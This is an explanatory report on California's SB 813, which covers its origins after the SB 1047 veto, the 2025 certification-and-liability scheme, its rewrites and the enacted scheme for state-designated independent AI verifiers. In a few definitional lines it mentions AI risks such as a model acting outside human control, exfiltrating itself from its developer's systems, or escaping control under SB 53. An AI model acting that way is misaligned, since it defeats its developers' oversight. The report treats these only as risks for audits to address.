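# California's SB 813 and its scheme for independent verification of AI systems

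## What SB 813 is and the terms it turns on

SB 813 is a California law about independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private organizations that assess the risks of artificial intelligence systems. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the Department of Technology, has until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will recognize IVOs.

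McNerney's March 2025 version would have done much more. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), to certify AI models and applications that met the MROs' requirements. Each applicant for designation would have submitted a plan for auditing developers, certifying their products, reporting on its work and dealing with failures. Certification would have been voluntary for developers, but if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defense to the lawsuit. The only exception, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was for intentional misconduct.

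The enacted law keeps little of the earlier versions beyond the idea that the state should recognize private verifiers. It gives the Attorney General no role and does not provide for certificates. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final wording and summarizes the earlier versions. The law defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A "covered AI audit" is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

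Some coverage of the signing wrongly described the audits as mandatory, including CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A companion bill that Newsom signed the same day, AB 1405, does impose a firm obligation, but on auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that GovOps must set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may conduct covered AI audits.

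The 2025 versions of the bill use the term "MRO", and versions from January 2026 on use "IVO". This report uses "verifier" for both. Drafts from the first half of 2026 put a new state commission in charge of the scheme, and documents from those months still describe that commission, but the enacted law does not include one.

### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

McNerney's bill followed a larger fight. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, which aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the Attorney General and keep the ability to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the work. ("Frontier" models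 are the most advanced ones of their time.)

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on the cost and computing power of training them, without considering where people used them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" as long as it rested on evidence.

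That same day he asked a group of experts to help the state find workable rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the group. It published a draft in March 2025 and its final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. The panel called third-party risk assessments "essential" for building evidence about the risks of these models, according to Inside Global Tech's *California frontier AI working group issues final report on frontier model regulation* (2025). It also recommended "safe harbors" for the people who carry out such assessments, similar to those that cover outside cybersecurity testers. A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from legal penalties as long as they stay within set limits. SB 813's early versions offered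 protection to the companies whose products passed assessment, rather than to the assessors.

Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced his AI bill about a week after the draft report came out. His office's announcement, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, linked the bill to the panel's call for third-party assessment. When Newsom signed the much-changed bill, McNerney described it as putting one of the panel's primary recommendations into law, in his office's announcement *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

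Wiener wrote a narrower successor to SB 1047, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, through a model's conduct, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

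An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the changes meant to satisfy opponents. Large developers do not have to use outside assessors, but they still have to describe their approach to using them and disclose how far they were involved when releasing a new model.

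The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) discusses several other bills that required audits in at least one version, including bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. As of July 2026, none had become law with that requirement. The Legislature was therefore writing rules for choosing AI auditors when no California statute required an AI company to hire one.

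### Negligence, strict liability and defenses

Much of the argument over SB 813 has been about lawsuits, and it is hard to follow without a few ideas from civil law.

The usual legal claim for an accidental injury is negligence. California's basic rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this failure caused actual harm. Suppose a company that sells software for steering delivery vans skips a test that any careful firm would have run, and a van hits a pedestrian because of a fault the test would have caught. The pedestrian has a good negligence claim. If the company had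 run every sensible test and the van had hit her anyway, she would probably have no negligence claim, even with the same injuries.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this kind of liability gives injured people a way to recover their losses and gives everyone else a reason to be careful, since they might have to pay.

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the company was. If a toaster leaves the factory with bad wiring and starts a fire that injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it had an excellent inspection program. A defect can also lie in a product's design or in missing warnings. The California Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's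 head. It is less clear how far the rule applies to AI, because courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

An affirmative defense is a fact that, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound. For example, a driver who ran a red light and injured a cyclist can still win by proving that the cyclist sued after California's two-year limit had passed.

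A rebuttable presumption does less. It is a conclusion that the court must draw from a proven fact unless the other side brings evidence against it. California courts presume, for instance, that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter reached its destination, but the addressee can testify that it never came. Once there is contrary evidence of that sort, the court weighs what it has before it in the usual way. (Some presumptions are stronger and make the other side prove that the conclusion is false.)

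"Liability shield" loosely means any rule, strong or weak, that protects a certified developer in a civil suit. SB 813 as it stood in March 2025 made the certificate an affirmative defense. By the end of April, McNerney had agreed to replace that with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence to the contrary.

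The switch from an affirmative defense to a presumption of reasonable care also changed which claims a certificate could affect. On its face, the affirmative defense covered all claims for personal injury or property damage except those involving intentional misconduct, so it would have included strict liability claims. The presumption would help only where reasonable care is in dispute, as in a negligence case, and not against a strict liability claim. The enacted law contains neither the defense nor the presumption.

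### Authors, sponsors and committees

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. The sponsor is usually an outside organization that proposes the bill or helps draft it, then campaigns for it. Official documents sometimes call the sponsor the "source". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists McNerney as author and the nonprofit Fathom as source. In Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill, and news reports often use the word that way for California bills too. For example, CIO Dive called McNerney the sponsor of SB 813.

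A bill has to pass both the Senate and the Assembly before it reaches the governor. In each house it normally goes first to one or more policy committees, which consider whether it is a good idea. For SB 813 these included the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before the hearing, committee staff write an analysis that summarizes the bill and gives the positions of interested groups. An organization can support a bill, oppose it outright, or take a conditional position such as "oppose unless amended", which amounts to an offer to negotiate.

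Bills that would cost the state money then go to an appropriations committee, which reviews the expense. If the expected cost is above a set threshold, the committee usually moves the bill to a holding list called the suspense file. The committee goes through the whole list at a single hearing shortly before a legislative deadline, releasing some bills and holding others, and seldom explains its choices. A held bill usually goes no further that year. AB 1405 was on the Senate committee's suspense file at the start of July 2026 and came off it in time for Newsom to sign the bill in September.

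Authors can also replace a bill's entire contents with something unrelated, a practice known as "gut and amend". This happened to SB 813, which would have made occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven when McNerney introduced it in February 2025. The AI text replaced that in March, so either month can appear as the date of introduction. Once the governor signs a bill, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number, and the final wording is known as the chaptered text. SB 813 is Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026 and is in sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code.

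### The people and groups involved

McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton and former member of Congress, chairs the state Senate's tax committee. Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, is an AI policy nonprofit. In 2025 it told Senate staff that it was one of the few organizations likely to qualify as an MRO. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, wrote AB 1405 and chairs the Assembly privacy committee, which also heard SB 813. She and McNerney announced in 2026 that they would work on the two bills together.

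Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed the 2025 version. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did two technology industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. So did Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who bring cases for injured people. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which works on technology's effects on elections and public life, wrote a joint letter of opposition with the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, which campaigns for a fairer technology economy. In 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both SB 813 and AB 1405.

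The bill's supporters and opponents changed along with its text. By July 2026, the bill no longer had a liability shield, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the opponents as technology trade associations and the supporters as AI safety groups.

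## How the 2025 scheme would have worked

McNerney's amendment of March 26, 2025 proposed adding five short sections to the Government Code, numbered 8898 to 8898.4. The enacted law uses the same numbers for quite different rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) has the full March text. The first section defined the terms. The others covered how the Attorney General would choose MROs, what plan each applicant had to submit, what an MRO had to do, and what effect a certificate would have in court.

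In this invented example, Alder is a nonprofit whose doctors and software testers want to certify medical AI. Marlow is a small company that makes Tally, an app that suggests insulin doses to hospital nurses. Tally runs on a large language model that Marlow rents from a much bigger company.

Marlow and the bigger company would both have counted as developers. The bill defined a developer as anyone who develops an AI model or application deployed in California, with no minimum for size, revenue or computing power. An application was any software that uses AI models for tasks that typically require human intelligence. Marlow could have sought a certificate for Tally, and the bigger company for its model, but neither would have had to.

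### Choosing the verifiers

Alder would have started by applying to the Attorney General, as almost any organization could have. The bill defined an MRO as an entity that the Attorney General had designated as an MRO and that did an MRO's work, a definition that the California Senate Judiciary Committee called circular. Descriptions of the bill were more specific, but they differed. McNerney's office called MROs nonprofit panels and promised that their safety standards would be public, but the March text did not require MROs to be nonprofits or to publish their standards. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* listed nonprofits, industry consortia and accredited standards bodies as possible MROs.

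The Attorney General would have had to weigh four things. The first was Alder's staff and their qualifications. The second was the quality of its plan for making sure that developers took "heightened care" and followed standards based on best practices. To judge that plan, the Attorney General would have assessed the "viability and rigor" of Alder's testing methods and procedures, and whether it had an adequate plan to develop measurable standards. Alder could therefore have been designated before it wrote any standards.

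The third factor was independence from the AI industry. If one of Alder's directors used to work for Marlow, or if an AI company had given Alder money, the Attorney General would have had to decide how much that mattered. The bill set no threshold, but it required each applicant to audit its own independence every year and report the findings.

Finally, the Attorney General had to consider whether the applicant served a particular part of the AI industry, though the bill left open whether specializing helped an applicant. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a tailored plan did not limit what an MRO could certify afterwards. Alder could have tailored its plan to medical software, won designation because of its doctors, and then certified a self-driving system.

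The Attorney General then had to decide whether Alder's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the products it would certify. The bill departed from the theory behind it by not defining an acceptable level of risk. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised Fathom, had developed that theory, called "regulatory markets," with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators, which compete to achieve them. A regulator would keep its license only if it could show that its approach produced those outcomes.

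In *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, the host's example of such an outcome was that autonomous vehicles must be safer than human drivers. An official could check that against crash figures. The March text set no such goal for insulin dosing or anything else. Alder would have proposed both how safe Tally had to be and how to make it that safe, and the Attorney General would have had to judge the proposal without a benchmark.

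The Attorney General could have accepted or rejected a plan but not modified it. If Alder's plan had been strong on testing but weak on incident reports, the office could presumably have rejected it, explained why and waited for a better one, but the bill set out no procedure for this and no deadline for a decision.

The bill also required the Attorney General to designate "one or more" MROs. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and its allies took this to mean that the Attorney General had to designate one even if no applicant was good enough. Such an obligation is hard to reconcile with the duty to find that a plan ensures acceptable mitigation of risk, and the bill did not establish which duty took priority. The problem could easily have come up, since Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify.

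A designation expired after three years. Alder could then have applied for a new one.

### What the plan had to contain

Alder's plan had to cover ten subjects:

1. Audits. Alder had to explain how it would check that developers took heightened care and followed best practices, both before and after release. For Tally, that might mean reviewing Marlow's tests on old patient records and later checking how its suggestions worked out on the wards.
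2. High-impact risks. The bill named cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; "malign persuasion", meaning the use of AI to manipulate people; and model autonomy and exfiltration. Autonomy here means a model acting outside human control. Exfiltration means a model leaving its developer's systems, through theft or through its own actions.
3. Disclosure. Alder needed a way to make sure that developers told it about the risks they found, the incidents they had and what they were doing to reduce risk.
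4. Scope and duration of certificates. The plan had to cover what a certificate would apply to, how long it would last and how large an update would require a new one. If Marlow moved Tally to a newer language model, this part of the plan would have determined whether Tally needed another assessment.
5. Data for public reporting. Alder had to describe how it would combine test results from different developers, what kinds of data it would track, and how it would protect trade secrets and limit antitrust risk. (Competitors that share information through a common body can face accusations of collusion.)
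6. Security vendors. These are outside firms that test AI products. If Alder meant to use them, it had to explain how it would train and certify them.
7. Whistleblowers. The plan had to include protections for people at certified developers who reported problems, and a way to enforce them.
8. Remediation. Alder had to set out what would happen if a developer stopped meeting its requirements after certification.
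9. Effects on society. Alder needed a way to report wider risks and benefits that came to light during audits. It might find, for instance, that nurses who relied on Tally were forgetting how to calculate doses themselves.
10. Other governments. The plan had to explain how Alder would work with federal agencies and other states. For a product like Tally, this would probably include the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

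For seven of the ten items in a plan, the bill required only the applicant's "approach" and set few or no minimum requirements. A plan that promised surprise inspections and one that relied on the developer's own paperwork would both have included an approach to auditing. Certificates could have lasted one year or ten. How rigorous plans had to be would have depended on how strictly the Attorney General judged their quality. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and its allies argued that the Legislature had given the office too little direction to make that judgment. In April, McNerney agreed to have the Attorney General write baseline requirements for plans.

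The list also fitted some applicants badly. Even a plan tailored to one market segment had to contain all ten elements, so Alder would have needed an approach to nuclear threats, though a sentence or two would presumably have been enough. The second item mostly lists risks that people associate with the most powerful general-purpose models. Only the general aim of preventing injury covered Tally's most likely failure, a wrong dose.

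Some of these promises would also have been hard to enforce. Alder was supposed to protect whistleblowers at Marlow, but the bill gave it no power to fine Marlow or order it to rehire someone. In practice, Alder could have threatened to take away Tally's certificate.

### Getting a certificate

Suppose the Attorney General designates Alder, and Marlow asks it to assess Tally. Marlow wants the certificate mainly as a defense against injury lawsuits, and perhaps also because hospitals would trust a certified product. The bill left the price and the terms of the assessment to Alder and Marlow.

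Alder's auditors would have examined how Marlow built and tested the app. They might also have relied on a security vendor for "red teaming", in which testers attack a system or try to provoke dangerous behavior. The bill let either the MRO or the developer hire the vendor, so Marlow might have paid the firm whose results Alder used. The Attorney General would have had to consider Alder's independence from the industry, but the bill had no equivalent test for vendors. For them, it relied on the training and certification method in Alder's plan.

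To get the certificate, Marlow had to show heightened care. The phrase suggests more than the ordinary care that negligence law requires, but the bill did not define it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce asked for a definition and for objective criteria to replace phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" and "viability and rigor". The vagueness would have mattered because each MRO set its own requirements. A rival of Alder's might have required much less of a dosing app, and its certificate would have provided the same defense in court.

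The bill was also unclear about who or what would be certified. One provision had MROs certify that developers and security vendors exercised heightened care. Another had them decertify models and applications, and the defense in court depended on the model or application being certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee could not tell which was meant. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that developers would receive the certification. If so, Marlow's certificate might have covered Tally's next version or a different app. If the certificate covered only Tally, Marlow would have needed another for each new product. McNerney resolved this in April by agreeing that MROs would certify specific models and applications.

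At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on April 29, Senator Akilah Weber Pierson asked whether a certificate would be valid for one year or five (transcript in CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2025). McNerney compared it to a software update, saying that a certificate would apply to a particular version as of a particular date, and that how long it stayed valid would depend on how the technology changed.

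Weber Pierson was thinking of health care tools that had seemed unbiased until their users looked back at their own patient data and found signs of bias. Similarly, Tally's suggestions might be too high for patients with kidney disease, and the hospitals might take 18 months to notice. McNerney's witness replied that the standards would include monitoring and a system for reporting incidents, and that decertification still needed work. Weber Pierson did not vote for the bill that day. The March text addressed duration only by having each applicant propose its own rules in its plan.

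If Alder had refused the certificate, Marlow could still have sold Tally to hospitals. AI policy researcher Anton Leicht saw this as a basic weakness of private governance. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he wrote that its enforcement mostly comes after a product is in use, and that private bodies have no legal power to stop a reckless release. His criticism is a little too sweeping for developers that applied before launch, since Alder's audit had to cover their work before release. But it is right about any developer that never applied or that released its product without waiting for the result.

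### Losing the certificate

Suppose that Tally has its certificate, Marlow switches it to a newer language model, and doses for patients with kidney disease start coming out too high. Alder's plan would largely have determined what happened next. The plan might have required Marlow to get a new certificate before the switch. It should at least have required Marlow to report the errors, and Alder could then have told Marlow to go back to the old model or add a warning.

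If Tally still did not meet Alder's requirements, the bill required Alder to decertify it. This was one of the bill's firmer duties, although Alder had written the requirements itself. The bill set no deadline for the decision and did not require Alder to warn Marlow or hear its side. Alder also did not have to announce the result, so a hospital that had bought Tally because of its certificate might not have learned that Tally had lost it.

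The defense applied if the product was certified when the injury happened, so the date of decertification mattered. If a patient received an overdose while Alder was still deciding whether to decertify the product, Marlow could have used the defense, but not for an overdose the day after decertification. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and its allies objected that a developer would keep its protection even after its MRO had begun decertifying it.

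Marlow might also have complained, since the bill gave it no right to appeal. The Reason Foundation saw a legal risk in giving private bodies enforcement powers without clear limits. It cited a 2024 federal appeals court decision against the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US stockbrokers, over the expulsion of a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The comparison is loose because a brokerage expelled by FINRA can lose its business, while Marlow could have kept selling Tally without a certificate.

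### Reports and records

Every MRO would have had to send an annual report to the Legislature and the Attorney General. Alder's report would have had to combine information about what AI models could do and their actual and potential risks and benefits for society, then assess whether the available tests and safeguards were good enough. Alder might have reported, for instance, that nobody had a reliable test for dosing software.

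The report also had to cover Alder's certifications of developers and security vendors, along with the combined results of its assessments. Alder had to list the fixes it had prescribed and say whether the developer or vendor had made them. This list would have included Marlow's failure to correct Tally. Finally, Alder had to report any risks beyond personal injury and property damage, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, and say whether existing safeguards dealt with them.

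These reports could have shown legislators which kinds of products kept failing and where testing was weak, but they would have been less useful for catching a dangerous product quickly. Developers had to disclose incidents to their MRO, but the bill did not require the MRO to pass them on to the state. The Attorney General might have first read about the insulin errors many months later, as part of a total. SB 53 is much stricter on this point, with a 15-day reporting limit for the frontier developers it covers.

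MROs would also have had to keep documents related to their work for ten years. The documents would have helped anyone investigating an old certification, but the bill did not specify who was entitled to see them. This rule is easy to confuse with the original bill's rule for occupational therapists. The March amendment deleted that earlier rule, but Pillsbury still listed it in its summary of the AI bill.

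### Revoking a designation

The Attorney General could revoke an MRO's designation on any of five grounds, but did not have to.

The first was that the MRO's plan was "materially misleading or inaccurate". If Alder had claimed to employ kidney specialists and had none, that would probably have been enough, but a minor mistake would not. The second was that the MRO "systematically" failed to follow its plan. Showing this would have required evidence of a pattern, such as a year of skipped audits.

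The third ground was a material change that compromised the MRO's independence from the AI industry. This might have applied if Marlow's main investor had become Alder's largest donor. It would not have covered a conflict of interest that already existed when the Attorney General designated Alder, although hiding such a conflict could have made the plan misleading.

Under the fourth ground, the Attorney General could act if new technology had made the MRO's methods obsolete, even if the MRO had done nothing wrong. Alder's tests, for example, might have assumed that an app stays the same between updates, while newer apps adjusted themselves after every patient. Proving that the old tests no longer kept risk at an acceptable level would have taken technical expertise.

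The fifth ground was that a product the MRO had certified caused "a significant harm". This did not require fault by Alder either. A death from an insulin overdose would surely have counted, but it is less clear whether a hundred mild overdoses would have. The Attorney General would also have had to show that Tally caused the harm. Lawsuits might not have helped much with this, because a certificate could have ended a case before the court looked into the cause.

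The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and its allies thought the grounds were too narrow. They objected that an MRO could mislead the state if the deception was immaterial, break its plan if the breaches were not systematic, and certify products that repeatedly caused harm if none of the harm was significant. That is a fair reading of those three grounds, but the fourth gave the Attorney General considerable discretion because it did not depend on misconduct or injury.

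Fathom, describing its general model for such schemes, wrote that an attorney general could revoke an MRO's license for negligence, but negligence was not one of the five grounds in SB 813. If Alder had carelessly approved a faulty app and Marlow had fixed it before anyone was seriously hurt, the Attorney General would have had trouble finding a ground for revoking Alder's license. Fathom also wrote that reckless or grossly negligent developers would lose their protection in court, whereas the March text made an exception only for intentional misconduct.

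Revocation was also the bill's only penalty for misconduct by an MRO. There were no fines or suspensions, and the Attorney General could not order an MRO to correct a problem while letting it keep its designation. If an MRO's misconduct was moderate, the Attorney General could only close down its certification business or do nothing. If it was the only MRO, revocation would have left developers with nobody to certify their products until the Attorney General found a replacement.

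The bill also did not specify what would happen to an MRO's existing certificates if it lost its designation. The defense required a product to be certified "by an MRO" at the time of the injury. If Alder lost its designation, Tally's certificate might have lapsed at once because Alder would no longer be an MRO. But the certificate might also have stayed valid until its own expiration date because Alder was an MRO when it issued it. The same question would have come up if Alder's three-year designation had expired and it had not reapplied.

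### The Attorney General's capacity and the cost

The scheme would have put a heavy load on the Attorney General's office. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no specific provision for monitoring MROs beyond their annual reports and self-audits. It reported that several groups doubted whether the office had the resources or technical skill to do the work. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted a state body with technical expertise, which it said "would not be the AG's office". TechNet raised similar doubts at the April hearing.

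Weber Pierson asked McNerney why he had chosen the Attorney General. McNerney replied that he had looked at other organizations and that this was "the least bad place to put it". In the CalMatters transcript, he also said that the office would oversee governance and accountability and would not make technical decisions. That does not fit the March text very well, because the Attorney General had to judge the rigor of an applicant's testing methods and might later have had to decide whether new technology had made them obsolete. An office of lawyers could have hired engineers or consultants, but the bill did not provide for that.

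The people whose ideas shaped the bill had recognized the need for expertise. *Regulatory Markets* calls for governments to develop the skills to evaluate private regulators and to make the threat of losing a license realistic. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, another Fathom adviser, proposed a government commission to license private regulators. He preferred that the federal government do this, partly because he thought it had the most relevant expertise. A new commission would also have had to hire experts, but licensing would have been its main work, whereas California's Attorney General would have had to add it to the office's other duties.

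The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), written for a hearing on May 12, listed the Department of Justice's costs for designating MROs as "unknown, potentially significant". The bill's March text included no way to recover these costs, but by May it allowed the Attorney General, who runs the department, to charge applicants and MROs fees to cover reasonable costs.

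The committee's staff estimated that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500, so ten extra days would cost roughly $105,000. They thought the rebuttable presumption in the May version could make cases more complicated, and suggested it might encourage people to bring claims they would not otherwise have brought, even though it was designed to help defendants.

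## How the bill was rewritten and what the enacted law does

Legislators amended McNerney's March 2025 scheme seven more times before Newsom signed the bill, moving control of the scheme from the Attorney General to a proposed state commission and then to GovOps. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists the dates, committee actions and roll calls.

### 2025: approval, then the suspense file

The Senate first assigned the bill to its committee on business and professions, when the bill was still about occupational therapists. After the March rewrite, it went to the Judiciary Committee, which approved it 10–0 on April 29, 2025, with three members not voting. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, voted in favor, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

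The vote overstates support for the bill, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee passed it only on condition that McNerney amend it. The committee's staff had described the March text as providing "civil immunity". The amendments, added on May 1, replaced the affirmative defense with the rebuttable presumption. They also required the Attorney General to write baseline requirements for MROs' plans and rules on MROs' conflicts of interest, after consulting interested groups.

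On May 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to put the bill on its suspense file, and on May 23 it held the bill there. The bill could still move again the following January, because California's legislative sessions last two years and this was the first year of the session.

### January 2026: a commission replaces the Attorney General

McNerney rewrote the bill on January 5, 2026. The new version required GovOps to set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated the verifiers, now called IVOs, and advised state agencies buying or using AI. Applicants still had to submit a risk-reduction plan, and an IVO still had to carry out its plan and report every year on whether the available tests and safeguards were good enough. The official summaries on CalMatters show that this rewrite also deleted the presumption of reasonable care, so the liability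 shield was gone eight months before the bill became law.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released the bill on January 22 by a vote of 5–2, and the two no votes were the first recorded against it. The full Senate passed it 31–7 on January 27, four days before the deadline for bills left over from 2025.

### June and July: two levels of standards

The bill then waited in the Assembly until June 16, when McNerney amended it again. This version moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, a new agency for business regulation and consumer protection. The commission would have had seven members, including people from a large AI business and a small one, an academic expert on AI safety, and representatives of workers and civil society. The Attorney General or a deputy would also have had a seat.

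The June version's main innovation was to have the state set standards for AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two levels. A "minimum compliance standard" would have helped auditors determine whether a system met the requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would have identified systems that went substantially beyond those requirements and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. IVOs would have been the auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standards. Outside experts could have proposed such standards to the commission, which could also have run voluntary pilot programs to test its standards.

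For Tally, the invented insulin app, an auditor using a minimum standard might have checked that Marlow had the controls California law requires of medical software. An IVO using an advanced standard would have assessed whether the risk of a wrong dose was low enough, given which patients the app served and how badly an error could hurt them. The March 2025 text lacked a benchmark, and the June version would have had a public body write one.

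The Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 11–2 on July 1, with another set of amendments, some of which changed the commission's membership. Encode, an AI advocacy group, had objected that the governor would appoint most of the members, so McNerney gave one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee. The amendments also reserved a seat for an accountant with experience of AI work, replacing the seat that the June version had reserved for the president of the state accountancy board.

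Those changes lasted less than two months, but other July amendments are still in the law:

- The state must consider whether a prospective IVO has competent staff and can manage conflicts of interest.
- It must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and avoid making companies do the same work twice.
- It must review its criteria "regularly". The June version had required a review at least once a year, which the committee thought could leave the commission reviewing its work constantly.
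- An audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit.

### August: the commission disappears

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on August 5 and released it on August 13 by a vote of 11–3. Amendments that day removed a clause under which SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, so either bill could then become law without the other.

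The largest change came on August 24, when McNerney removed the commission and both levels of standards and gave the remaining work to GovOps, with a deadline of January 1, 2028. GovOps would decide what made a good verifier, but nobody in state government would write a standard for a safe AI system. The amendment also restored the annual report by IVOs, which the June version had dropped, but required much less in it. The last amendments, on August 26, included changing "registered" IVOs to "designated" IVOs.

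By removing the commission, McNerney also removed the basis for one of the California Chamber of Commerce's objections, that seven people could not know enough to set standards for every industry. The change came so late that no policy committee in either house held a hearing on the design that became law. The Assembly suspended several procedural rules in August to keep the bill moving, and LegiScan's history shows no committee hearing after August 13.

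Both houses voted on August 30, the day before the session's deadline. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes unanimously. The official history records that vote as 37–0, while the roll call on LegiScan shows 39–0.

| | March and May 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
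| **Who designates verifiers** | Attorney General | A new commission under GovOps | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | GovOps |
| **What a verifier does** | Sets its own requirements and certifies AI products | Carries out the risk plan in its application | Assesses whether AI systems go well beyond legal minimums | Assesses AI risks and identifies the metrics and methods for doing so |
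| **Effect in court** | Affirmative defense in March; rebuttable presumption of reasonable care from May | None; presumption deleted | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| **Verifier's annual report** | Risks, safeguards and combined results of assessments | Adequacy of tests and safeguards | None | Methods, and changes in governance, funding and application details |
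| **Revocation** | Five grounds in the March text | Not in the official summary | Commission writes procedures for suspending or removing auditors | GovOps writes procedures covering six matters |

### The endorsements and the signing

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 only after the Legislature had passed it. The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), backed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on September 9. Newsom signed SB 813 the same day, so the endorsement did not affect the text and probably had little effect on his decision.

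Lehane wrote that OpenAI would rather have independent technical assessments required by the federal government, which could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until Congress acted, he wrote, California could help establish "the rules of the road" for a national system. He added that OpenAI had not supported some of the four bills in the past but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not specify which bills.

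Anthropic had been asking for much more than SB 813 provides. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks arrive sooner, and the government could block the release of a model that did badly. In a policy framework published with the essay, Anthropic also asked governments to write standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. SB 813 is a modest step toward that last request, but it requires no tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the committee's list of the bill's supporters in July.

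In his signing statement, Newsom said "concerns raised in recent incidents" confirmed that AI needs meaningful safeguards. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he also called on the federal government to pass strong national rules, because state action would not be enough. McNerney's office justified acting at the state level by describing the federal government as "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

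### How an organization becomes an IVO

The law's five sections are short, and most of them are instructions to GovOps. (The legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the chaptered text, but the site's own summary, which it marked as verified on September 15, still describes the abandoned commission.)

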